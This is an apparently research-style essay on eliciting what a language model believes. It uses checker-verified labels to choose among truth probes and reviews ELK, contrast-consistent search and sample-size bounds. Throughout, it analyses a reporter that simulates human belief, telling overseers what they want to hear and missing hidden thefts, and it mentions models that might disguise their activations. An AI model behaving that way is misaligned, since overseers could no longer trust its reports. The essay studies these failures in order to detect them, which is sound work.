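# Machine-checkable questions as trusted labels for finding what an AI system believes

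## Why labels that do not depend on human judgment are wanted

A machine-checkable question is one whose proposed answer a mechanical procedure can confirm or reject, even if finding the answer is very hard. For example, nobody may be able to find the two prime factors of a number several hundred digits long, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed primes and compare the result with the number. In AI safety, such questions might help researchers find out what a language model takes to be true. A model may have several internal signals that each behave like a mark for "this statement is true", and an outsider who wants to know the model's own view has to pick one. Researchers can score the signals against the answers to checkable questions, in the hope that the signal that gets these right also gives the model's view on questions nobody can check.

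### What human labels reward

Trainers normally teach a model to answer truthfully by showing it answers that people wrote or approved. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model that learns to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and one that learns to earn high ratings may produce errors that its raters cannot detect. They add that making models bigger probably won't fix this by itself, because the fault lies in the training objective rather than the model's abilities.

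A year earlier, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had illustrated the difficulty with a story in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI runs the locks and sensors of a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple episodes in which they can see for themselves what happened.

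Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the room into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it, the predictor must represent the theft somewhere in its calculations, because otherwise it could not have predicted the fake picture. The direct translator would then say that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator would say that it is still there, because a person watching the video would think so.

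The two agree on the training episodes, so the training score cannot separate them. If the human labellers make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it copies them. Christiano and colleagues reason from worst cases and object that nothing in the procedure rules out the simulator. They do not claim that training would produce it.

The simulator is also hard to rule out by requiring some general property of honest answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews the main families among 197 proposed remedies and gives a counterexample to each. One family would reward reporters whose answers vary with the state of the world, since the simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is there or only a picture of it is. But a reporter can earn that reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a human viewer would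 consider possible.

### Activations and probes

Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in such a list by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A truth probe is a probe, usually linear, that uses activations to classify a statement as true or false. Researchers usually fit the weights on statements with known labels, adjusting them until the probe's outputs match the labels.

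A probe is attractive because it does not depend on what the model says. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when, and only when, the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Researchers can then test whether the activations still track the right answer while the output is wrong.

A common score for probes is AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher value than a random false one. If two true statements get 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones get 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC near 0 is nearly as useful as one near 1, because the probe still separates true statements from false ones but gives the false ones higher values.

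A signal that scores well may still not count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the signal should be right often enough, be logically consistent, work the same way across subjects, and play a part in what the model does. An AUROC on one set of questions is evidence only about accuracy.

### Contrast-consistent search

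Burns and colleagues tried to find a truth probe without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They wrote out each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then fed both texts to the model and recorded the activations. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not succeed merely by detecting which word came last.

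The probe gives each text a probability of being true; call them p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, averaged over all the questions:

(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term penalises the probe when the two probabilities do not add up to one. A probe could avoid this penalty by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises uncertainty. With 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No", the total is 0.01; with 0.5 for both, it is 0.25. Neither term uses a label. Kaarel Hänni, a theorist who worked on extending the method, compares it to defining "electron" as whatever makes the sentences of physics about electrons true. One writes down the relations a concept must satisfy and searches the model for something that fits.

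Across ten datasets and five models, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The averages leave out a sixth model because it had trained on most of the test material. In one model, a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of the output from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. So the activations held something the output did not always reveal. But the questions were about film reviews, short stories and reading passages, where people know the answers. What is true and what people think is true nearly coincide on such material, so high accuracy doesn't show which of the two CCS found.

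The formula also doesn't settle whether a high probe output means "true" or "false". If the values in the example are swapped, to 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", the total is still 0.01. A probe that is wrong about every question can therefore score as well as one that is right about every question. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which uses the labels for one yes-or-no decision. They also sketch a way to avoid even this use of labels, based on conjunctions. "A and B" is true only when both parts are true, so truth and falsehood behave differently under "and".

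A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, exposed a worse gap. It proved that a probe tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the best possible value of the formula. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question that contains the letter z, and the reverse for every other question. This probe is perfectly consistent and confident, so it gets the best possible score of zero without tracking whether the answers are true. The theorem does not prove that a linear probe can express every such property or that training would find it, so the team also ran experiments.

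They added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, then trained CCS fifty times on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. A substantial number of the runs produced a probe that perfectly detected which word had been added. The runs differed only in their random starting weights, so the same activations can yield different features from run to run. In a more realistic version, the prompt reported the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes learned Alice's opinion of the film instead of the review's own sentiment. This is a small-scale example of a human simulator, although the prompt strongly encouraged the result by calling Alice an expert whom everyone copies. A model with instruction training needed an even more insistent prompt before it showed an equally clear effect.

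### A few bits left over

Burns anticipated part of this. He thought that existing models probably represent something like "what a human would say is true" and little else, and that a future model with more than human knowledge might also represent its own view. CCS could then return either. His plan for such a model rests on four hypotheses. The first is that the model will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. The second is that researchers can find all of them with something like CCS, for instance by repeatedly searching for a feature that does not correlate with those already found. The third is that one of these features is the model's actual belief. The fourth is that identifying which one takes only a few bits of information, which researchers can supply without labels.

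A bit here is one yes-or-no decision, so three bits pick one candidate out of 8 and ten bits pick one out of 1,024. Burns guessed that one to three bits would remain and thought that even ten would make little difference. If he is right, producing the list of candidates is almost the whole problem.

He proposed using uncertainty to settle the last bits. On a question that only the superhuman model can answer, a "what a human would say" feature should be close to fifty-fifty, while the belief feature should be confident. People are often confident and wrong, so he would choose questions on which nobody has an opinion. If the list also includes a feature for "what a misaligned AI would say", confidence does not distinguish it from the belief feature, since both are confident. For that case he had only a tentative idea, that lying takes deliberate effort and so the liar's own representations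 should make its lies easier to predict. All of this assumes that the model is not trying to disguise its activations.

Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind doubted that there are few candidate features and that choosing among them is easy. A very capable model would have reason to simulate many other agents, some as knowledgeable as itself, and might store their knowledge much as it stores its own. Some of these features might appear only under particular prompts. One could even be a copy of the model's own view that differs only on the point in question, because imagining oneself mistaken is a useful way to reason. The true answers researchers have might not be enough to distinguish such similar features. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated label-free methods to have the same problem, but this is a hypothesis they have not proved.

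### Answers from a checker

The alternative keeps Burns's list of candidates but drops his fourth hypothesis, using trusted labels to settle the remaining bits. A trusted label marks a statement as true or false without relying on anyone's opinion of the statement. The checker is the procedure that produces the label, and the witness is the short piece of evidence that often makes the checking possible.

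Few people could tell at a glance whether the statement "8,051 has a prime factor below 90" is true. The witness is the pair 83 and 97. Multiplication confirms that their product is 8,051, and a few trial divisions confirm that both are prime. The same witness shows that the statement would be false with 80 in place of 90. For numbers several hundred digits long, checking the factors is still quick, but judging the statement without them is hopeless.

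In programming, the question might be whether any program under twenty lines passes a given set of tests. Such a program is the witness, and the checker runs it. For theorems, the checker can be the kernel of Lean, a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs in a formal language. The kernel is Lean's small core program, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows. If it accepts a proof that the square of every odd number leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 8, that statement is labeled "true". A statement is labeled "false" if the kernel accepts a proof of its negation.

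To choose among the candidate truth features, a researcher would show the model many such statements without their witnesses and keep the candidate whose answers match the checker's. The labels also show which end of a feature means "true", since a reversed candidate would disagree with the checker almost every time. If there are few candidates, a modest number of labels is enough. A feature for "what people believe" should do badly on hard instances, where unaided people have no particular belief, unless it represents what people would believe after running the checker and accepting its result. Unlike Burns's test, which measures only how confident a candidate is, this test measures whether the candidate is right, so it also rejects a candidate that is confidently wrong, provided that the candidate is wrong about factoring.

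Most of the doubt concerns that proviso. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe two existing routes to truthful answers on tasks beyond human ability. One, called easy-to-hard generalization, trains on easy tasks in the hope of right answers on hard ones. The other uses no external labels. The paper warns that the datasets behind the good results on both routes may make them look better than they are. Training on checkable questions resembles the first route, but difficulty is less of an obstacle because even very hard questions can have checkable answers. The larger gap is in subject matter, since checkable questions cluster in mathematics and code, and the vault's owner wants to know whether a diamond has been stolen. The plan therefore depends on what *Standards for Belief Representations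 in LLMs* calls uniformity, which here means that the same feature must mark both true theorems and true reports of theft.

This proposal has no easily identified founding paper and is best described as a combination of known parts. The closest early precedent seems to be a suggestion by Hänni, Laurito and colleagues, in *[RFC] Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, to add a few labelled statements such as "1+1=2" to CCS and see how its performance changed. Such a label could be used to determine which end of a probe means "true", but because everyone knows that 1+1=2, it could not be used to distinguish a model's belief from a human's. Hänni and colleagues worried about recovering the beliefs of some simulated agent, and proposed studying that separately by training probes on what, for example, North Korean state news would call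 true. One reader replied that the labels would be more informative if they came from a single domain and the test came from another.

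## How many checked answers it takes to choose among a few candidates

A few dozen checked answers can be enough to choose among a handful of candidate truth features, because a wrong candidate is unlikely to get them all right. In the simplest case, researchers have a fixed list of k candidates, one of which is right about every question. Each of the others, the rivals, is wrong on at least a share e of the questions in a pool. The researchers draw questions at random from this pool and discard a candidate as soon as it disagrees with the checker.

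### Eliminating the rivals

Take a rival that is wrong on 20% of the questions, so that e is 0.2. It gets one random question right with probability 0.8, two with probability 0.64, and thirty with a probability of about 0.0012. In general, a rival survives n questions with probability at most (1 − e)^n. Multiplying by the number of rivals gives an upper limit on the chance that any of them survives:

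(k − 1)(1 − e)^n

With eight candidates and thirty questions, the limit is 7 × 0.00124, or about 0.9%. This limit holds even if the rivals tend to fail on the same questions, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* uses the same two steps to prove a more general theorem. The table gives how many answers bring the limit down to 1%.

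| Candidates | Rivals wrong on 2% of questions | Rivals wrong on 20% | Rivals that guess (wrong on 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 228 | 21 | 7 |
| 8 | 325 | 30 | 10 |
| 1,024 | 571 | 52 | 17 |

Adding candidates requires few extra answers. Each doubling of the list takes one more answer if the rivals guess, and about three more if they are wrong on 20% of the questions. This supports Burns's view that ten remaining bits would be little worse than three, since the difference is only seven answers when the rivals guess. Rivals that are rarely wrong take far more answers to rule out, and a rival that is never wrong on checkable questions can't be ruled out by any number of them. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give a slightly looser formula, n = (1/e) ln(k/d), where n is the number of answers, e is the rivals' error rate, k is the number of candidates, and d is the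 allowed chance of failure. Halving e doubles n, but n grows only with the logarithm of k.

Researchers won't usually know e, but they can choose the number of questions and solve for the error rate instead. After 30 questions, there is at most a 1% chance that any of eight candidates with an error rate of 20% or more still has a perfect record. After 300 questions, the same is true for error rates of about 2.2% or more.

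The number of checked answers needed also depends on which questions are used. If 90% of the statements are true, a rival that marks everything "true" is wrong only 10% of the time, so equal numbers of true and false statements work better. The questions must also be independent. Thirty statements about the factors of the same number provide much less evidence than thirty statements about different numbers, because a rival that is right about one will often be right about the rest.

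### Why the list has to come first

The formula applies only to candidates listed before anyone looked at the labels. Someone who searches for a candidate afterwards can find one that fits by luck. *Occam's Razor* gives an extreme case, a table that stores every labelled example and answers everything else arbitrarily, say with "false". The table matches the sample perfectly but is no help in predicting the labels of new examples.

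A linear probe trained on a small sample can fit nearly any labels. If each list of activations contains 4,096 numbers, then for almost any thirty statements there are weights that reproduce any set of true/false labels, including random ones. A perfect score on the thirty labels used to train the probe is therefore no evidence that it tracks truth.

A label-free search such as CCS avoids the problem if the researchers finish it before they score anything. If they need labels to find the candidates, they can set aside a second batch for choosing among them. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) does this in one of its proofs, building two predictors from some parts of the data and comparing them on another, independent part.

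Every variation that the researchers try counts as a candidate. Reading eight features at each of 40 layers makes 320 candidates, which raises the number of checked answers needed from 30 to 47. This is a small increase, but the formula gives the right number only if the researchers count every candidate. Adjusting a candidate after a poor score and testing it again on the same labels is a worse problem, because the new version depends on those labels and the formula no longer applies.

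### When the right candidate also makes mistakes

Real candidates make mistakes. A candidate with 71.2% accuracy, the average for the CCS probes that Burns and colleagues trained, has about one chance in 27,000 of answering thirty questions in a row correctly. Even a candidate with 95% accuracy would make at least one mistake in thirty questions almost four times out of five. Eliminating candidates after one wrong answer would usually throw out the one the researchers want, and a single false label could also eliminate it.

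Researchers can keep the candidate with the most correct answers. Suppose the right candidate, the one that tracks the model's own view, is more accurate than every rival by at least g. For each question, score +1 if the right candidate is correct and a given rival is wrong, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Over n questions, the expected total is at least ng. The rival can tie or win only if the actual total is at least ng below the expected total.

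Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such a shortfall. In the form given by MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, it covers sums of independent numbers that each stay within a fixed range. If every range has width w, the sum misses its expected value by t or more in a given direction with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nw²)). Here w is 2, because the scores run from −1 to 1, and t is ng. The probability is then at most exp(−ng²/2). Multiplying by the k − 1 rivals and requiring the result to be no more than d gives

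n ≥ (2/g²) ln((k − 1)/d)

With eight candidates, a gap of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 1,310 answers. A gap of 0.05 takes about 5,240, four times as many. Going from eight candidates to 1,024 at a gap of 0.1 raises the count to about 2,310, which is less than double.

A gap of 0.1 is plausible for hard questions. Suppose a model knows the answer for a fifth of the statements and guesses at the rest. Its belief feature will be right 60% of the time, while a feature for "what people believe" will be right 50% of the time if people have no idea. But if the model has to guess at every statement, the gap is zero and more labels won't help. So the questions have to be hard for people, but the model has to be able to answer some of them. The method also assumes that the model's own view is the most accurate candidate. If another candidate is more accurate, extra labels make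 the method more likely to pick the wrong one.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, derived nearly the same formula for a similar problem with image and text classifiers. They trained a network with several output heads that all had to fit the labelled data but give different answers from each other on new, unlabelled data. Then they used a few labels from the new data to choose a head. Their formula has ln(2k/d) in place of ln((k − 1)/d), which gives about 1,476 answers in the example. This number is higher because their proof requires every head's measured accuracy to be close to its true accuracy, although the best head only needs to beat each rival on the same questions.

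Both formulas assume that researchers choose questions at random, which wastes labels on questions where two candidates give the same answer, since those labels can't favour either. Suppose that the two differ on 20% of the questions and that the right candidate leads by 0.1 overall. It must then be correct on three quarters of the disputed questions, so its lead there is 0.5. Sampling at random from the disputed questions alone reduces the number of labels needed to choose between the two from 922 to 37. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) describes how sampling only where candidates disagree can multiply the difference in their error rates by one over the probability of drawing a disputed question, which is five in this example.

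The savings are large in practice too. In one of Lee and colleagues' tasks, a single label was enough to find the better of two heads when the researchers chose the image on which the heads differed most, while choosing images at random worked with 32 labels. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (2020) reports finding the best of 102 classifiers for the ImageNet photo collection with 90% confidence after labelling 13% of the examples. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar method, tested on more than 1,500 classifiers, needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method. These savings hardly matter for factoring statements, since a computer can produce thousands of labels quickly. They matter more for theorems, where someone has to find a proof before the kernel can check it.

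### Which end of a probe means "true"

CCS does not determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". These two readings are the candidates, and one is wrong whenever the other is right. If one reading is always right, a single checked answer eliminates the other.

With a 90% accurate probe, a single label would lead to the wrong reading 10% of the time, but a majority vote over five labels reduces this to below 1%. At 71.2% accuracy, the gap in accuracy between the two readings is 0.424, and Hoeffding's formula gives 52 labels for a 1% chance of choosing the wrong one.

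Researchers can also include both readings of every probe as candidates from the start. Eight probes then make sixteen candidates. In the always-right case, this raises the number of checked answers needed from 30 to 33, if every rival is wrong on between 20% and 80% of the questions. Burns and colleagues' label-free alternative, which joins statements with "and", only works if the model represents the combined statement correctly, whereas a checked answer doesn't depend on the model's logic.

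### Questions unlike the checked ones

These counts all concern error rates on the kind of question the researchers sampled. The theorem in *Occam's Razor* applies to a predictor's error on the same distribution that supplied the examples. A thousand factoring statements can show that a candidate is reliable on factoring statements of that size and wording, but they don't guarantee that it is reliable on a different kind of question, such as whether someone has stolen a diamond.

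Suppose that two candidates agree on every factoring statement but differ on 30% of statements about the vault. More factoring statements would not show which candidate is right about the vault, because the factoring labels and the unlabelled vault statements would be the same in either case. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that no method can work out a classifier's accuracy on a new kind of question from unlabelled examples of that kind and labelled examples of another, without some assumption about how the two kinds are related.

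Lee and colleagues trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from land birds on pictures in which every waterbird had water behind it and every land bird had land. A classifier that uses only the background can fit these pictures perfectly. On test pictures with all four combinations of bird and background, ordinary training reached 60.5% accuracy on average but only 7.0% on the worst combination. Their method reached 82.4% on the worst combination, but it used unlabelled pictures of the new kind to train the heads and sixteen labelled ones to choose between them. For questions that nobody can check, we would have the unlabelled examples but not the labels needed to choose between the heads.

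### Measuring how much a wrong choice could cost

Researchers can use unlabelled questions to find the most accuracy they could lose by choosing the worse of two candidates. They can run both on a large set of statements about the vault and count how often the answers differ. Measuring disagreement takes no labels, as *Black-box Generalization of Machine Teaching* (2022) notes for classifiers in general. Where the candidates agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates can differ by no more than their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 3% of the statements, choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy by at most three percentage points.

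By Hoeffding's inequality, the disagreement rate between two candidates measured on 10,000 randomly drawn statements is within two percentage points of the true rate with a probability above 99.9%. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, and the probability that all 28 measured rates are that close is about 98%.

If several candidates survive the checked questions, researchers can pick the one whose largest disagreement with any other survivor is smallest. They can also decline to answer whenever the survivors differ. If the right candidate is among the survivors, every answer given will then match that candidate's. Declining is useful if the survivors seldom disagree about the vault, but if they disagree on 40% of the statements, it leaves too many unanswered to be of much use.

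All of this relies on the right candidate being on the list. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tried to do without a list. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the chosen classifier on the old kind of question and disagree with it as much as possible on the new kind. To get an upper limit on the chosen classifier's error on the new questions, they add three terms: its error on the old questions, the increase in its disagreement with the critic from the old questions to the new, and a margin for sampling error. The limit holds only if the classifier's disagreement with the true answers doesn't increase by more than its disagreement with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg think this reasonable because nobody picks the true answers to make the classifier fail. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement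 Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that the accuracy of the limit depends on how well one estimates the increase in disagreement, and a poorly trained critic would make the limit too low.

A disagreement rate is also an average, and the cases that matter most may be rare. The direct translator and the human simulator in the vault story give different answers only when someone has deceived the camera. If that happens in one episode in a thousand, the two disagree only 0.1% of the time, yet the human simulator misses every theft hidden this way. Researchers who care about thefts would need to measure disagreement on episodes where tampering is likely. They can do this without knowing whether the diamond is still there.

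## Whether checked answers rule out a simulated human who runs the checker

Checked answers can rule out a signal that represents what people believe unaided, but not one that represents what a person would believe after running the checker. The second signal matches the checker's answer on every question the checker can settle and an unaided person's opinion on everything else. It fits the labels as well as the model's own view does, but it can be wrong about the questions researchers most want answered.

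### Three candidates and three statements

Suppose a city plans to store winter rain in the rock beneath it. The model has worked out that the water will dissolve arsenic and carry it into the wells, but engineers who read the plan would see nothing wrong. No procedure can check this before the city goes ahead. The table compares the candidates' answers to a claim about this plan, an everyday fact, and a theorem the model knows to be true.

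| Candidate | "Ice floats on water" | A hard theorem with a machine-checked proof | "The plan will leave the wells safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own view | True | True | False |
| Unaided human's belief | True | No idea | True |
| Checker-running simulator | True | True | True |

The statement about ice eliminates none of the candidates. A few dozen theorems like the one in the table would eliminate the unaided human's belief. Only the statement about the wells separates the other two candidates, and nobody has a trusted label for it. More theorems don't help separate them, because the elimination bound applies only to candidates that make mistakes on checkable questions. Someone who starts out thinking the model's own view is ten times as likely as the simulator should still think it ten times as likely after a thousand theorems, since both predicted every label equally well.

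The two candidates even make the same mistakes. Because the model doesn't see the proofs, the simulator can't really run the checker. It has to predict the verdict, and all it has to go on is the model's own knowledge of mathematics. If the model wrongly thinks that a theorem is false, the simulator will predict that the checker rejects it. The simulator therefore amounts to this:

simulator(x) = belief(x) if a checker can settle x, and human(x) otherwise

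This looks like an odd patchwork for a model to contain, and most replies to the problem appeal to that oddness in some way.

### Better labels, better simulators

Christiano and colleagues met the same difficulty when they looked for better labels for the vault. One of their ideas is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. Training on the operator's label then penalizes a reporter that simulates the observer.

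Checked answers don't count against a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues next let AI assistants help the operator do science. The simulator improves again, and now reports what people would believe if they had the best understanding the assistants could give them with limited computation.

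The Alignment Research Center describes the general pattern in its review of the prize entries. Researchers train the reporter on the judgments of better and better overseers, hoping it will learn the truth, but it may instead learn the judgment of an even better overseer who can also be fooled. One possible fix is to label each answer with the overseer who gave it, then ask for the answer of an overseer far better than any in the data. The center objects that the reporter may have learned how the data was produced, in which case its answer for an overseer who never existed could be anything.

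A checker gives the imagined person another, rather narrow tool. How much the simulator gets wrong depends on how the person uses the checker. Someone who can run a groundwater program might discover the arsenic, but only if they think to include arsenic in the program.

Christiano and colleagues accept that labels based on the truth would favour an honest reporter over a simple human simulator, but they deny that this is enough in the worst case. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the contest, it suspected that better data alone would not solve the problem and that a solution would have to look at the model's internal structure. Choosing among internal signals does look at that structure, but it has the same weakness as better data alone if the choice rests only on right and wrong answers.

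### What the patchwork costs

If researchers prefer the simplest candidate that fits the labels, they may choose the model's own view over the simulator. The simulator combines the model's view of mathematics with a human's view of everything else, so it needs a switch between them that the model's own view does not.

Both candidates need a way to read what the model thinks about mathematics, so that part cancels out. What remains is a comparison between two additions. The model's own view is simpler if

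cost of also reading its views on wells < cost of human belief + cost of the switch

The left side is close to zero if the model represents truth the same way on every subject. If it stores mathematics and groundwater in different forms, reading its views on groundwater requires a separate translation. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how complicated that translation could become. For example, if a model predicts the world in terms of atoms or fields, it would take a long translation to get from those to the number of people in a room. The complexity of simulating a human, by contrast, depends only on the human.

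The right side may be small in a language model. Training on human text rewards representing what people believe, and a simulator could reuse that representation. The switch may also be simple, because a statement in Lean's formal language looks nothing like a sentence about wells. Researchers could make the switch more complex by writing checkable claims in the same style as uncheckable ones. For example, a description of a delivery plan could claim that six lorries can cover every route on time and that residents will sleep no worse. A program can check only the first claim. The simulator would then have to work out which claims a checker could settle.

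However, a reporter may not need a separate switch between honest answers and simulated human ones. The Alignment Research Center considers a predictor that acquires a new way of predicting the world partway through training. A reporter that honestly translated the old way now needs another part for the new one, and a human simulator may be easier to add than a second honest translator. The reporter would then answer honestly where the model's knowledge takes the old form and as a human would where it takes the new one. The center similarly worries that a reporter trained on simulated worlds, where researchers know the truth, might be honest about the simulations but still give human beliefs about the real world.

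An honest reporter and a human simulator may also differ in computing time. The reporter can read off conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to reason from the evidence as a person would. Christiano and colleagues thought this might favour honesty if the training questions were hard enough for the simulator, and ARC left open the possibility of a trick for producing such questions. Factoring puzzles don't provide that trick against a simulator that runs the checker, because it also reads off the predictor's conclusions about factoring and so is slowed no more than an honest reporter.

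On other questions, human belief can be quicker to compute than the truth. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can infer that people will think the diamond is safe, but it may need much more computation to determine whether the robber takes it.

Christiano put the issue in similar terms when he replied to Burns's plan for finding a superhuman model's beliefs. He thought the core question was how simply a model represents truth, specifically how simple it is to decode "report the truth" compared with "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimizes the loss". Whether a method used labels mattered less to him. He thought the odds were better than even that reporting the truth is simpler, at least for some time past human level. Burns gave this about 75–80% and guessed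 that Christiano's figure might be 60%. Most of Burns's probability depended on researchers being able to change a model easily to make the hypothesis true, for instance by prompting it. Neither was estimating the chance of a simulator that runs the checker, so their odds are only a rough guide to it.

### What a linear probe can express

For the statements in the table, a linear probe doesn't need a switch, so its inability to implement one doesn't protect it from the simulator. A switch uses one signal to turn another on or off, which requires multiplying them, and a linear probe can only add signals.

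Let t be the model's own view and h the human's belief, with +1 for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for no opinion. Suppose a probe computes t + 2h and answers "true" if the total is positive. On the theorem, t is +1 and people have no opinion, so the total is +1 and the probe's answer matches the checker's. On the statement about the wells, t is −1 and h is +1, so the total is −1 + 2 = +1 and the probe gives the human answer. A single weighted sum therefore reproduces the simulator's row in the table.

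Checked answers can eliminate this probe if they include questions on which people are confidently wrong. Someone new to the birthday puzzle would probably agree that the chance of a shared birthday among 23 people is below one half. It is about 51% if all birthdays are equally likely. Here t is −1 and h is +1, so the probe outputs "true" and the checker marks it wrong. A probe must give t more weight than h to get such questions right. It will then also follow the model's own view about the wells, provided that both signals are as strong there. The test therefore needs checkable claims that mislead people, such as programs that look correct but fail, as well as very hard theorems.

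A probe could still be biased towards "true" whenever the subject isn't mathematics. With 2t + h + 2, it would label the statement that the wells will be safe as true, since −2 + 1 + 2 is +1. It would also label the negation as true, with a total of +3, so testing each statement along with its negation exposes the bias.

Two possibilities remain. The model may compute the whole patchwork and store it as one signal, which a linear probe could read. Or it may use one signal for mathematical truth and another for truth about the physical world. A probe could add the mathematical signal, which carries no information about wells, to the signal for human belief, and so behave like the simulator even on the birthday puzzle. Experiments on whether truth probes transfer between subjects are relevant to the second possibility.

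One reader of Burns's plan raised a more extreme version, in which a model stores each group of facts along its own direction. A probe can then have either sign for each group, and every combination gives consistent answers to a statement and its negation. With 20 groups, 12 of them checkable, the checked answers fix 12 signs and leave 2⁸, or 256, probes that fit equally well. The reader thought it unlikely that a model would store every fact separately, but expected models to store facts in groups, which they could combine once they needed a notion of truth. If so, Burns's hypothesis that there are only a few candidates would be wrong.

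### Why a model might compute it

If researchers only choose among signals that a model already has, the simulator matters only if training encourages the model to compute it. Ordinary training on text does so weakly. Programmers often write about code after they have run it, and mathematicians write about proofs that they or a computer have checked. Computing the checker's verdict on some matters and the writer's opinion on others would help a model predict what such people write next.

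The model wouldn't necessarily keep a combined signal for every statement it reads. It could keep its own view and the human view separate and combine them when the context requires it. Burns made a similar point about simulated individuals, arguing that a model has little reason to consider what Bill Gates in particular would think of every sentence.

Later training can provide a stronger reason. Developers commonly reward a model by checking its answers in mathematics and programming, and by using human ratings or a model of those ratings for other tasks. A system that learned to predict its own reward would predict the checker's verdict when a checker is available and the rater's opinion otherwise, which is very close to simulating a human who runs the checker. ARC told contest entrants to expect counterexamples of this kind, in which a model chooses its output to minimize whatever loss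 they train it on.

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano calls this behaviour the instrumental policy and describes it as learning to "tell humans what they want to hear". He believed it would eventually be a severe problem but didn't expect it in systems like GPT-3. Fine-tuning a reporter on checked answers together with human approval would reward the patchwork directly, whereas using checked answers only to choose among existing signals at least avoids adding to the incentive.

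### Confidence where nobody has an opinion

Burns's test keeps the candidate that is confident on questions where people have no opinion. It doesn't rule out a simulated human who runs the checker on hard theorems, because that simulated human is as confident there as the model. The test can rule out the simulated human on questions that no checker can settle, if people have no opinion on them.

For instance, the city might ask whether its plan will raise the water in the northernmost well by more than three centimetres. A person reading the plan would have no idea, so the simulator should be near 50/50. If the model has worked out the answer, its own view should be confident. Researchers can use any large set of uncheckable questions that the model can answer and people can't. They don't need to know the right answers, or to find a dangerous question like the one about arsenic, on which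 the simulator would be confident and wrong.

However, nobody can confirm that the model knows the answers. If it is also unsure about the well, both candidates will give probabilities near 50%. CCS also penalizes answers of 0.5, which may turn a faint human hunch into a confident answer. Leaving no-opinion questions out of the search would reduce this pressure toward confidence, but a probe trained to be confident on other questions might be confident on these too.

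The test also depends on which human is simulated. If raters prefer definite answers to "I don't know", a signal for what a rater would approve of, rather than what the rater believes, could be confident about everything. A signal that matches the truth on checkable questions and a misaligned AI's answers elsewhere would also be confident.

### Holding out a kind of question

Christiano proposed measuring directly whether honesty carries over to questions left out of training. His example is a model that has learned to predict both English and French text without a large set of translations. Researchers train it to answer English questions about French grammar and word meanings. Bilingual testers then ask about something the training didn't cover, such as whether a French author sounds angry or sad. The model uses tone to predict French text, so its answers show whether it reports what it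 knows.

In the version closest to the real problem, the kinds of question differ in how well people can answer them. People answer some kinds quickly and others with careful thought. On a harder kind, even careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch, and on the last kind, people never get the right answer. Training covers every kind but the last. Christiano wanted only three to five kinds of question in these experiments because he thought the real problem would involve a few large jumps rather than a thousand similar ones.

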